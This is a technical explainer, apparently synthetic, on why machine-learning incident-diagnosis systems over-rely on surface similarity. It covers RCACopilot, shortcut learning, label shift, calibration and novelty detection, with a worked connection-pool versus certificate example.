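# Over-reliance on Surface Similarity in Machine Learning Systems for Incident Diagnosis

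## How machine learning systems diagnose incidents from past cases

Operators of large computer services use machine learning to help find out why a service has failed. Many of these systems compare a new failure with earlier ones whose causes engineers have established, and use those cases to propose a cause. This method goes wrong when the new failure looks like an old one but has a different cause. A system relies too much on surface similarity when it bases its diagnosis on the resemblance even though evidence that would have distinguished the two failures was available.

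Engineers make the same mistake when they diagnose incidents themselves. Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies' sites and protects them from attack. On 18 November 2025, its network began returning 5xx responses, the HTTP codes for server errors. The errors surged, died away and surged again, which is unusual for an internal fault. The engineers suspected a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, a flood of junk traffic from many machines at once, and in their internal chat they worried that the recent series of large Aisuru attacks was continuing. By coincidence, the company's status page, which runs on another provider's infrastructure, went down at the same time. A columnist in SC Media attributed the suspicion to Cloudflare having just fended off some of the largest DDoS attacks on record.

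Cloudflare (2025) traced the errors to a change in database permissions, not an attack. The change went live at 11:05 UTC and made a routine query return duplicate rows. The query built a configuration file for the company's bot detection, and the duplicates pushed the file past 200 entries, the most that the software on each machine could load, so the software crashed. The errors came and went because the query ran every five minutes and at first only part of the database cluster had the new permissions. Manual investigation began at 11:32, and the team was confident by 13:37 that the file was the cause. Cloudflare does not say how much of those two hours the team lost by suspecting an attack.

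An *incident* is an unplanned event that degrades or interrupts a service and that someone has to diagnose and repair. The evidence for a diagnosis comes from *telemetry*, the measurements a running system emits. These include metrics (numbers over time, such as an error rate), logs (text records) and traces (the path of a request through services). A *symptom* is an observable effect of the incident, such as the 5xx responses. The *root cause* is the fault whose removal would have prevented the incident, in this case the permission change. *Root cause analysis* (RCA) is the process of working back from the symptoms to the root cause.

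### Three designs

The simplest design is a classifier that takes a fixed set of features of the incident, such as counts of certain log messages, peak values of metrics, and words in the alert. It scores each cause on a fixed list and outputs the highest-scoring one as the diagnosis, so it cannot diagnose a cause that is missing from the list. Engineers label past incidents with their causes, and training adjusts the classifier to match those labels as often as possible. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, is a common choice for telemetry, and FastText, which uses averaged word vectors, is common for text.

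Retrieval systems diagnose a new incident by finding similar past ones, so they don't need a fixed list of causes. A model turns the text of every past incident into an *embedding*, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar content have vectors that are close together. When a new incident arrives, the same model embeds its description, and a nearest-neighbour search finds the closest stored vectors. Each match gets a *similarity score*, which is higher the closer the two vectors are. The system returns a ranked list of past incidents with their recorded causes, which an engineer can read or a program can merge into a ranking of causes. Because the new incident's cause is still unknown, the system can only use its description to find matches.

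A large language model can do the last step. In one design, the prompt contains the new incident and several retrieved ones with their causes, and the model writes a diagnosis or picks a category. Learning from examples in the prompt, without further training, is called in-context learning. In another design, the model works as an agent with tools. It queries the log store, uses the result to choose the next query, and stops when it settles on a cause. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on language models for log analysis, found that retrieval and tool use were among the recurring designs and that root cause analysis had grown fast in the most recent years.

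### RCACopilot, from alert to category

RCACopilot, a Microsoft system from 2023, combines retrieval with a language model. Its designers documented it in enough detail for a reader to trace an incident from start to finish. In *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested it on an email service that delivers about 150 billion messages a day.

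The process starts when a monitor raises an alert. Each type of alert has its own handler, a decision-tree workflow that on-call engineers built by hand. The handler queries logs, stack traces and metrics, and it can narrow its scope from a group of servers to a single machine. In one incident, the logs recorded two failed probes out of two with an unknown-host message, which looks like a fault in name resolution. In fact the machine had run out of ports. The handler had also collected socket counts, which showed that a single process held 14,923 of the machine's 15,276 open UDP sockets. Chen and colleagues point out that the error log and stack trace alone would not have revealed this.

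Diagnostic text of this kind can run to more than 2,000 tokens (word fragments), so a language model condenses it to between 120 and 140 words. Meanwhile a FastText model, which the team trained on the service's own past incidents, embeds the original text, and RCACopilot scores every past incident *b* against the new incident *a*:

similarity(a, b) = 1 / (1 + ‖a − b‖) × e^(−α·|T(a) − T(b)|)

Here ‖a − b‖ is the straight-line distance between the two vectors and T is the date. The first factor equals 1 when the two embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The second factor lowers the scores of older incidents. The team set α to 0.3, so if T counts days, an incident from ten days ago keeps about 5% of its score. RCACopilot then takes the five best-scoring incidents, each from a different cause category.

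In the final step, GPT-4 receives the summary of the new incident and a list of options, made up of the retrieved incidents with their categories and an entry reading "Unseen incident". It must choose the option most likely to have the same root cause and explain its choice, and engineers review the result. If none of the retrieved incidents fits, GPT-4 can create a new label. It labeled one new incident "I/O Bottleneck", and the engineers later classified it as a full disk.

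The evaluation used 653 incidents from one year, three quarters for training and one quarter for testing. RCACopilot reached a micro-F1 of 0.766. With exactly one label per incident, this equals *top-1 accuracy*, the share of incidents for which the first-ranked cause is correct. Macro-F1, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones, was only 0.533. Trained on the same data, XGBoost scored a micro-F1 of 0.022 and a FastText classifier 0.076. Chen and colleagues attribute these low scores to the many categories with very few examples. GPT-4 without any past cases scored 0.026, probably in part because it could not guess the team's private category names.

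The system's accuracy depended heavily on the information it received about the incident. Micro-F1 was 0.379 with only the alert's type and scope, which describe a symptom. It rose to 0.689 with the collected diagnostics and 0.766 with a summary of them. Adding the alert information to the unsummarised diagnostics lowered the score from 0.689 to 0.525. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that too much information hurts the model. The alert may also have drawn the model towards past incidents with the same symptom, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

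RCACopilot is now dated. The products that vendors were selling or announcing in late 2026 tend to give a newer language model direct access to the running system. Amazon's DevOps Agent starts from an alarm, reads logs, route tables and recent configuration changes, and presents a cause and a repair plan for a person to review, according to Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026). In November, ResolveAI released a model it had trained only for this work. By the company's own figures in Business News This Week's *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model*, training raised the pass rate of a single investigation from 6.9% to 38.8%. In December, Stevens (2026) reported in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that the vendor NeuBird makes its agent the incident commander and has it call in people when it needs their judgement.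 Some customers are more cautious. Junghun Kim, an engineer at the games publisher Krafton, said in TechTarget's *Datadog shops* that AI can still judge incidents wrongly, and his company uses it only to assist human responders.

### How often the past repeats itself

In the email service's data, 93.80% of the recurring incidents came back within 20 days, and one category occurred 22 times within a week. Chen and colleagues explain that engineers may not have removed the cause the first time, or the service may depend on something else that keeps failing. Still, 163 of the 653 incidents (24.96%) belonged to a cause category that had never occurred before.

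*Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) uses a much larger record of 101,308 incidents from more than a thousand services of one cloud provider. For each new incident, the researchers retrieved the 20 most similar past incidents, put them into the prompt with their causes, and had GPT-4 write the root cause. On six automatic measures of how closely its text matched the engineers' own, GPT-4 scored on average 49.7% higher with the retrieved incidents than with none. With 20 past incidents picked at random, the gain was only 5.9%, so most of the benefit came from the similarity. The owners of 28 incidents also rated the answers for correctness, giving GPT-4 an average of 2.47 out of 5, compared with 1.72 for an older model trained on incident data.

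In one successful case, GPT-4 traced a blocked repair task to a bug in how data about a server rack was inherited. Its wording followed the description of a retrieved incident's cause almost phrase for phrase. The answer was right because both incidents had the same cause. If the causes had differed, the same copying would have produced a fluent but wrong diagnosis.

In this record, 18.8% of incidents had a past match with a similarity score above 0.8, 10.7% had none above 0.2, and the remaining 70% or so had a best match in between. The scores measure how similar the incident descriptions are, and the study does not report how many close matches shared a cause. Zhang and colleagues write that the method's "effectiveness heavily relies on the coherence of root causes among similar incidents". As a counterexample, they note that a connection timeout between two services may come from a broken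 network link or from a task that has stopped responding.

Saha and Hoi (2022), in *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps*, built Incident Causation Analysis (ICA), which extracts symptoms, causes and fixes from about 2,000 written investigations and searches them by symptom. In a trial at Salesforce after deployment, engineers compared ICA's predictions for 50 live incidents with the causes they had found themselves. For 28 incidents, the list of predictions contained a close match, at an average rank of 3.07. The engineers judged the other 22 (44%) to be novel. By their judgement, then, ICA found the cause whenever it was in the record, but could offer only past causes for the novel incidents. Even when the list contained a match, it was often not at the top. Among the eleven matches that Saha and Hoi print, the right cause ranks first in two.

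Estimates of how often incidents recur differ widely because each team counted something different, so the claim that "most incidents repeat" depends on what counts as a match. Three quarters of the email incidents fell into a known category of cause, while only about 6% of the Salesforce incidents shared at least half of their wording with an earlier incident, across symptom, cause and fix.

### Surface features and shortcuts

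A *surface feature* is a visible property of an incident, such as the alert type, wording, service name or most prominent metric, that can be the same under different root causes. *Discriminating evidence* is an observation that is likely under one candidate cause and unlikely under the others. An observation *e* helps separate two causes *c*₁ and *c*₂ when the ratio P(e | c₁) / P(e | c₂) is far above or below 1. At Cloudflare, a high rate of 5xx errors was consistent with both an attack and a bad file, but an attack would not easily have explained a crash message from the proxy software about the size of that file.

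The email service's records include two categories of incident in which messages sat in the submission queue for a long time. In one, the cause was an invalid setting entered by a customer, and in the other, it was a network problem that had cut off the authentication service. The invalid setting also produced an error about missing tenant settings, which is the discriminating evidence. A *symptom-matched pair* is two incidents like these, with the same surface features, different root causes, and discriminating evidence available for both.

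Symptoms generally fall into broader groups than causes do. When Saha and Hoi grouped the Salesforce incidents automatically, the largest group of symptoms (busy connection pools and many active requests) covered 20.65% of incidents, while the largest group of causes covered 4.7%. The incidents with these symptoms must therefore fall into at least five groups of causes. Because the method grouped incidents by wording, different descriptions of the same cause may have inflated the number of groups, but the gap is large.

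Suppose a system sees only the stuck submission queue. The network problem occurred 22 times in the email data and the invalid setting 11 times, so the rule "a stuck submission queue means a network problem" would be right for 22 of these 33 incidents. This association is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in this data because of what happened to break that year and need not hold in general. A *shortcut* is a decision rule built on such a correlation. It scores well on familiar data and fails when the correlation no longer holds. The rule is the best guess available from the queue alone, but it is a mistake to stop at that guess when the logs contain an error message that would identify the cause.

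### Three ways the data can change

Correlations break down when the data a model is used on differ from its training data, which is called *distribution shift*. If S is the symptoms and C is the cause, the data follow the joint distribution P(S, C) = P(C) · P(S | C), and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

The mildest kind of shift changes how often symptoms occur, P(S), but not how likely each cause is given the symptoms, P(C | S). For example, a service may double its customers and produce more alerts, while each alert still points to the same mix of causes. The rule the system learned from past cases remains correct, but the system may face combinations of symptoms for which it had few examples.

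In *label shift*, P(C) changes while P(S | C) stays the same, meaning that causes occur in different proportions but each still produces the same symptoms. If engineers repair the email service's network, for example, the next year might bring only 2 network incidents but again 11 with an invalid setting. A stuck queue looks the same as before, but the rule that was right in 22 of 33 cases is now right in 2 of 13. A new cause category is the extreme case because its probability rises from zero, and a classifier with a fixed list of causes cannot give the correct answer.

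P(S | C) can also change, so that a known cause produces different symptoms. Ma and colleagues describe logs as evolving continuously with software updates and configuration changes. A new release may reword an error message, or add automatic retries that turn timeouts into slow responses. A known fault then looks like a new one or, more problematically, like a different known fault.

In practice these changes overlap. The frequency of a symptom is a sum over causes, P(S) = Σ P(c) · P(S | c), so a change in the mix of causes usually changes the mix of symptoms too, and an operator who watches the symptoms will notice the change. The exception is when two causes produce identical symptoms. One can then replace the other without changing P(S), and a monitor that checks only incoming symptoms will not detect the replacement.

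## Why a classifier learns the symptoms instead of the cause

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the causes that engineers assigned to past incidents. Any feature that predicts the assigned cause lowers the loss, even if it has nothing to do with how the failure happened. If nearly all past incidents with a certain symptom had the same cause, the classifier can get most of them right from the symptom alone, and learning to use evidence of a rarer cause would correct few additional errors.

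### The pool and the certificate

An invented example shows the effect in numbers. A service has a record of 200 incidents. In 180 of them it had used up its connection pool, the fixed set of database connections that its processes share (cause A). In the other 20 a security certificate had expired (cause B). Requests time out in 95% of the pool incidents and 90% of the certificate incidents, which makes 171 + 18 = 189 incidents with timeouts, and

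P(A | timeouts) = 171 / 189 = 0.905

A model given only the timeouts should output 0.905 for the pool, which is correct for this record. But the probability of A is already 180/200 = 0.900 before considering any symptoms, and the timeouts raise it by only half a percentage point because they are nearly as common under B. The model has therefore mostly learned how often each fault occurred.

Engineers then fix the pool bug, and in the next 200 incidents the mix reverses to 20 A and 180 B. Each cause still produces timeouts at its old rate, so this is label shift. The true probability of A given timeouts is now 19/181 = 0.105, but the model still outputs 0.905. It therefore ranks A first, which is wrong for 162 of the 181 incidents with timeouts.

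We can now add a gauge that shows whether the pool is full. It reads full in 90% of pool incidents and 5% of certificate incidents. Among incidents with the same cause, its reading is independent of the timeouts. The counts below are expected values, so some are fractions.

| Incidents with timeouts | Old A | Old B | P(A), old mix | New A | New B | P(A), new mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 171 | 18 | 0.905 | 19 | 162 | 0.105 |
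| Gauge full | 153.9 | 0.9 | 0.994 | 17.1 | 8.1 | 0.679 |
| Gauge not full | 17.1 | 17.1 | 0.500 | 1.9 | 153.9 | 0.012 |

The 0.5 is easiest to calculate using odds. In the old record, the odds that the pool is the cause are 180 to 20, or 9 to 1. Timeouts multiply the odds by 0.95/0.90, which raises them to 9.5 to 1. A gauge that is not full multiplies them by 0.10/0.95, or 1/9.5, which makes them even, a probability of 0.5.

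With the gauge, a model trained on the old record no longer strongly favors the pool when the pool isn't full. It gives the pool a probability of 0.5, so an engineer has a reason to check the certificate. But the true probability under the new mix is 0.012. The gauge can't correct the remaining error, because its factor of 9.5 is right in both periods and the error comes from the outdated starting odds of 9 to 1. With a more lopsided record of 190 pool incidents and 10 certificate incidents, the model would still favor the pool, at 0.68, when the gauge is not full. Replacing the old starting odds is a separate repair, covered later with the remedies.

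The old record also gives a model only a weak incentive to use the gauge. A model that ignores the gauge and always names the pool is right for 171 of the 189 incidents. A model that uses the gauge is right for 153.9 incidents when it is full and for 17.1 of the remaining 34.2, whichever cause it names. That total is also 171, so a team that compared the two models by top-1 accuracy would see no benefit. The average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true cause, does fall, from 0.31 to 0.15. Many classifiers minimise this loss, and one that minimised it perfectly would use the gauge. Whether a real model learns to use it depends on how hard the evidence is to extract.

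### Why training finds the simple feature first

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by where they work. Some rules fit only the training examples. Shortcuts also work on new examples from the same source but fail when the source changes, while the intended rule still works. In the paper's demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in images where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It scored well on new images with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned location, which separated the training images as well as shape did.

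That account shows why a shortcut can survive training, but not why training should arrive at location before shape. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference by treating learning as compression. A learner has to describe the labels in as few bits as possible, and the description includes the model itself:

total cost = L(p) + N · D(p)

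Here L(p) is the length of the model *p* in bits, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label from using *p* instead of the true probabilities. With few examples, L(p) makes up most of the total, so a simple, rough rule gives the smallest total. As N grows, the rough rule's errors add more bits, until a longer and more accurate model gives a smaller total.

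In the pool and certificate example, the formula shows that ignoring the gauge loses about 0.23 bits per incident with timeouts, or 44 bits over all 189. A learner of this kind would use the gauge only if the rule for reading it added fewer than 44 bits to the model. One threshold on one number might fit within that limit, but a rule that finds the telling error line among thousands of log lines could easily exceed it. With a tenth as many incidents, the limit would be only 4 bits.

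Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. The network was trained to classify each digit as smaller or greater than 5, and the digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue. Networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was larger. Across all configurations, the training-set size at which they switched correlated at 0.976 with the size the theory predicted. More data did not always help. When the images also carried watermarks that were hard to learn but highly predictive, networks with enough data switched from using shape to memorising the watermarks. A classifier trained on a long incident record could similarly memorise server names or deployment numbers if these happen to correlate with causes. The theory assumes that competing models use entirely separate features, and Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks mix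 many partly informative ones.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a simple feature can keep a network from learning a better one. In their setup, the label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input agrees with the label in most examples. They trained a two-layer network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes many small adjustments, each based on a batch of examples. Accuracy approached 100% where the third input agreed with the label and 0% where it disagreed, even when there were enough examples for the network to have learned the true rule if the third input had carried no information.

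Early in training, the weight on the third input grows exponentially. Once the network classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, those examples hardly affect further adjustments, so learning slows and the true rule remains suppressed. Some incident evidence also has to be interpreted in combination. For example, high database load may point to one cause when traffic is also high and to another when traffic is normal.

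The proof holds only when the share of contradicting examples shrinks to zero as the number of inputs grows. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule without forgetting the spurious one. Their result therefore fits a record in which one cause accounts for almost all incidents. It applies less to a single pool gauge, which is as simple a feature as the timeouts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives the same order of learning in a different simplified model, also for early training.

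The preference for simple features depends partly on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) tested networks on collages that joined a digit to a photograph. Each unit in a network applies an activation function to its input, and networks with the common ReLU activation relied mostly on the digit. The researchers also had the system learn other activation functions, which shifted the reliance towards either the digit or the photograph. With enough training steps, though, the models returned to the simple features. None of these experiments used incident data, so they support the mechanism but don't show how strong it is in operations.

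### Spurious features in incident records

How much a classifier can rely on shortcuts depends on what the records contain. In *An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems*, Chen, He and colleagues examined the incident reports of 20 Microsoft services to see how companies route incidents to teams. On average, monitors generated about 91% of the reports from templates, and people wrote the rest. Much of a report's wording therefore reflects which monitor fired, and different causes can set off the same monitor.

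Time and place can mislead a classifier in a related way. A monitor that checks a service at regular intervals can file a new report at every check while a fault lasts. If the fault spreads, other monitors file reports too. One broken component can thus produce many reports that are close together in time or location. A classifier that treats them as independent examples may learn to associate a certain region, or a certain week's wording, with that cause. The triage study recommends using these correlations to route reports, which makes sense while the fault lasts, but after the repair they point to a cause that no longer exists.

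Service and team names carry the same kind of information, because services differ in what usually breaks. Geirhos and colleagues describe a parallel in medicine, where a classifier detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. An incident classifier can use a service name in the same way if nine in ten of that service's past incidents had one cause.

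Text that engineers add after the diagnosis creates a different problem, because it is missing when the model has to make its prediction. In the triage study, teams could record the information they had used to resolve an incident before closing the report. A model trained on closed reports could learn that a comment about renewing a certificate means an expired certificate, but new incidents would have no such comment. This is an inference from how teams keep incident records, and the triage study did not measure it. The general error is common in security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences and found that 73% had at least partly trained models with information that would not be available in practice.

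The labels can also cause this problem. Several classifiers in the triage study learned from past reports labeled with the team that resolved each incident. This is the right target for routing, but it identifies who made the repair rather than what caused the incident. Labels that record the repair have a similar weakness, because engineers often restore a service before they look for the cause. They might reboot an abnormal database server, for instance, and the label "rebooted server" would cover many different faults.

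Other labels restate the symptom. Chen and colleagues tested RCACopilot on email incidents that included a category called DeliveryHang, in which mailbox delivery hung for a long time because a message queue had grown past its limit. A classifier can score perfectly on this category by repeating the symptom already described in the alert.

### Evidence from security classifiers

Security researchers have tested for shortcuts more directly than operations researchers have, often by removing a suspect feature and measuring how the score changes. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers and found spurious correlations in 20% of them. They could not tell whether some of the others had the same problem, because those papers did not try to explain the models' decisions.

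In a reproduction, two published detectors of malicious Android apps had to tell 1,000 malicious apps apart from 10,000 harmless ones from Google's store. One detector found 96.4% of the malicious apps when they came from Chinese app stores, but only 84.6% when they also came from Google's store. The web address of Google's store was among the five features that counted most towards "harmless", so the detector had partly learned where an app came from. Its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because harmless apps made up ten elevenths of the data. If most incidents were pool faults, overall accuracy would hide errors on certificate faults in the same way.

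Templates caused a larger drop in accuracy in a task where a model identifies who wrote a program. The programs came from a coding competition, and most participants had pasted their own template into every entry, including code they never used. After Arp and colleagues removed the unused code from the test programs, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training programs and retrained, the drop was only 6% for one method and 7% for the other. The programs also contained evidence of each author's style, which the methods could learn once the easier clue was gone.

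In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) later found a similar problem in newer systems. On a small, balanced dataset, neural networks relied heavily on the empty space that a compiler leaves in a program file, and less on the compiled code.

Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, examined 3.6 million traffic records from a test network of connected devices. A single computer had sent 99.5% of the attack traffic, excluding one type of attack that worked through many machines. The dataset's creators had also recorded each attack type in its own period, so timestamps alone could separate much of the attack traffic from the harmless traffic.

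Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model on different sets of features and tested them on unseen recording sessions. Using only traffic behaviour, such as packet sizes and the timing between packets, LightGBM (a tree method like XGBoost) reached a macro-F1 of 92.58%. Adding timestamps raised this to 99.28%. The test sessions came from the same recording periods as the training sessions, so the model could use the time as a shortcut, and the gain would not carry over to attacks at other times. A linear model gained nothing from timestamps because it cannot pick out separate time periods as decision trees can. The shortcut a model learns therefore depends on the type of model as well as the data.

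Removing the most obvious identifier may not help much. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, advises replacing exact network addresses with broad classes such as "local" and "global", then checking whether spurious correlations remain. When Roy and Minu removed all machine addresses, LightGBM's score fell only from 88.36% to 88.07%. It rose to 92.58% when they also removed port numbers and protocol details, and they take this as a sign that those fields had also tied the models to the test network. All four kinds of model improved, but the size of the rise is uncertain because scores varied by 6 to 8 points across three random splits.

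### Ignored evidence and absent evidence

A model may wrongly attribute an incident to the usual cause of its symptoms for two reasons. It may have failed to use evidence in its input that distinguishes the actual cause, which is over-reliance on surface similarity, or the input may have contained no such evidence. Without that evidence, the model receives indistinguishable inputs for incidents with different causes, and training cannot teach it to separate them.

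After the mix of pool and certificate incidents has reversed, the best possible rule using timeouts alone is to always name the certificate. This is right for 162 of 181 incidents, and no rule using only timeouts can make fewer than 19 errors. With the gauge and the correct mix, the best rule is to name the pool when the gauge is full and the certificate otherwise, which leaves 10 errors. The old model makes 162 errors, most of them because of the outdated mix and a smaller number because of the missing gauge.

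A model can misdiagnose an incident because it lacks the necessary evidence or because it fails to use it, and which of these happened depends on what data the system collected. In the email service's port-exhaustion incident, a model that gave name resolution as the cause would have lacked the evidence if it had only the error log. If it also had the socket counts, it would have failed to use them.

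A designer can also remove evidence before the model receives it. Arp and colleagues examined VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code, including code that writes more data into a buffer (a reserved block of memory) than it can hold. Buffer size was a shortcut in the dataset. For example, 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 were in harmless code. Brackets, commas and placeholders for numbers were among the symbols that influenced the network most. A simple linear classifier that used only short runs of symbols found 96.3% of the flaws, against 81.8% for VulDeePecker at the same rate of false alarms, so some of the flaws VulDeePecker missed were detectable from the same code. But the preparation step cut every snippet to 50 symbols and replaced numbers with placeholders. In some snippets this removed the buffer's size or the length of the text going into it,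 so no model could determine whether the text would fit.

Comparing several models on the same input can suggest which failure is occurring. Some attacks in Roy and Minu's data were DNS beaconing, in which infected devices contact their controller through name lookups. None of the four kinds of model detected any of these attacks from traffic behaviour alone. With contextual features such as ports and protocol details, recall reached 27.78%. Roy and Minu also found that the three nonlinear models had almost identical overall scores, and concluded that the features limited performance.

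That conclusion is plausible, but agreement between models does not prove it. Beaconing made up only 0.15% of the recorded traffic, so missing it adds very little to a model's training loss. Several models could ignore the same weak evidence for that reason. Retraining with more weight on beaconing would help distinguish the two explanations. If detection stayed at zero, the more likely explanation would be that the evidence is absent.

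In the triage study, the best classifier, a neural network, named the right team for 71% of all reports but for only 52% of those that engineers had first sent to the wrong team. The reason for this gap is again unclear. The same wording may have misled both the engineers and the classifier. The classifier read only the reports' summaries and descriptions, so it may also have lacked the facts that later identified the right team.

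## Why the wrong diagnosis comes with high confidence

Many diagnosis systems report a confidence score with the cause they name, so that engineers can decide how far to trust the diagnosis. In the example of the connection pool and the expired certificate, engineers fix the pool bug, which lowers the true probability that the pool is the cause to 0.105. The model whose only input is timeouts still puts that probability at 0.905, because it calculates it from the timeouts and the old record, neither of which reflects the repair.

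### What a confidence score measures

A classifier computes a raw score *z* for each cause on its list. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

With two causes, the softmax output depends only on the difference between their raw scores, so a lead of 2.25 for the pool gives it an output of 0.905. Training with log loss pushes each output towards the share of past incidents with the same features that had that cause. The output therefore estimates P(C | S) in the training record, assuming that the true cause is on the list. This estimate applies to the present system only if P(C | S) has not changed since.

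A retrieval system's similarity score is not the probability that two incidents share a cause. RCACopilot's score, for example, falls as a past incident gets older, whether or not that incident had the same cause. What counts as a high score also depends on the texts being compared. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) describe an assistant for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers. The assistant retrieves past incidents only above a cosine similarity of 0.55, where 1 means that the vectors representing two texts point in the same direction. They chose this threshold because Kubernetes alerts share so much vocabulary that even unrelated incidents look similar.

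A language model generates its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its answer. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) examined the stated confidence of PROBE, a system that diagnoses Wi-Fi faults from recorded network traffic. Across 104 reference cases, 71% of the stated confidences were exactly 0.95, however difficult the case. They were barely better than random guessing at separating cases that needed review from those that did not (AUROC 0.57, where 0.5 is chance). *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026), apparently using the same cases, found that accuracy did not rise steadily with stated confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that training on human preferences can make stated confidence less reliable and increase overconfidence.

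Another approach, sampled confidence, is to run the model several times on the same input and measure how often it gives the same answer. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) deals with small language models whose responses can begin with the same analysis and end in different diagnoses. Such disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is less informative, because a misleading past incident in the prompt can produce the same error in every run.

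### Calibration

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p

If a system is calibrated, 80% of the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of how far a system departs from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts *n* diagnoses into *M* bins by confidence and compares the accuracy of each bin with its average confidence:

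ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|, for m = 1 to M

Here |B_m| is the number of diagnoses in bin *m*, so fuller bins count for more. In the example, the model assigns the pool a confidence of 0.905 for every incident with timeouts, which puts them all in one bin. In the old record, its accuracy is also 0.905, so the ECE is 0. After the mix reverses, accuracy is 0.105 and the ECE is 0.80. A model trained with the pool gauge has a lower ECE of 0.46, mainly because it assigns each cause a confidence of only 0.5 when the gauge is not full.

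The perfect score in the old record doesn't mean that the model's confidence can be used to spot wrong answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that a predictor that attaches the same confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated if that number equals its overall accuracy, but its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The timeouts-only model does this for incidents with timeouts. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of recalibrating language models that act as judges, relies mainly on log loss and the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. It treats ECE as a secondary measure, partly because the value depends on how the evaluator draws the bins.

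Engineers often correct poor calibration with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant fitted to held-out labeled examples. If those examples come from the old record, the timeouts-only model already looks perfectly calibrated, so the fitted constant is 1 and the confidence stays at 0.905. Most calibration research has likewise focused on test data from the same distribution as the calibration data, according to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025).

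Calibration can become much worse when the training and test distributions differ. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) examined image classifiers trained on photographs and tested on sketches. Their expected calibration error (ECE) exceeded 55% before any correction, and the paper's method often brought it below 15%. But the method is designed for *covariate shift*, the mildest kind of shift, in which P(C | S) stays the same.

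That assumption fails in the pool and certificate example. Importance weighting, a standard correction for covariate shift, gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs. Here it would multiply the weight of old incidents with timeouts by 0.96 and the weight of those without timeouts by 1.73. But all incidents with timeouts receive the same weight, so the pool's share among them is still 0.905. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* notes that label shift has its own reweighting and calibration procedures, so a team has to know which kind of shift it faces before choosing a correction.

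### Why novelty detectors miss the error

A novelty detector flags inputs that differ from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. One checks whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, and the other checks whether the model is uncertain which known label to assign. Neither would flag a certificate incident with timeouts, because the timeouts-only model received the same input in 189 of its 200 training incidents and is 90.5% confident in its answer.

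The paper's main criticism is that training a classifier only on cars and trucks does not require it to learn the features that distinguish a dog from either. Better features might solve that problem, but they would not make this certificate incident look new, because the training data already included certificate incidents with timeouts. The input is familiar, but the probability of each cause given that input has changed.

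A detector can also compare many recent inputs with the training data. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) recommends using multiple inputs to detect a shift in their distribution. In the example, however, the share of incidents with timeouts falls only from 94.5% to 90.5% while the right answer reverses. Between two batches of 200 incidents, a drop of this size is about 1.5 standard errors, which can easily happen by chance. Each batch would need about 330 incidents for the drop to be significant at the 5% level. Even then, the alarm would show only that timeouts had become slightly less common, not that the diagnoses had become wrong.

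Other signals change much more:

| Share of all incidents | Old period | New period |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Pool gauge reads full | 81.5% | 13.5% |
| Confirmed cause is the certificate | 10% | 90% |

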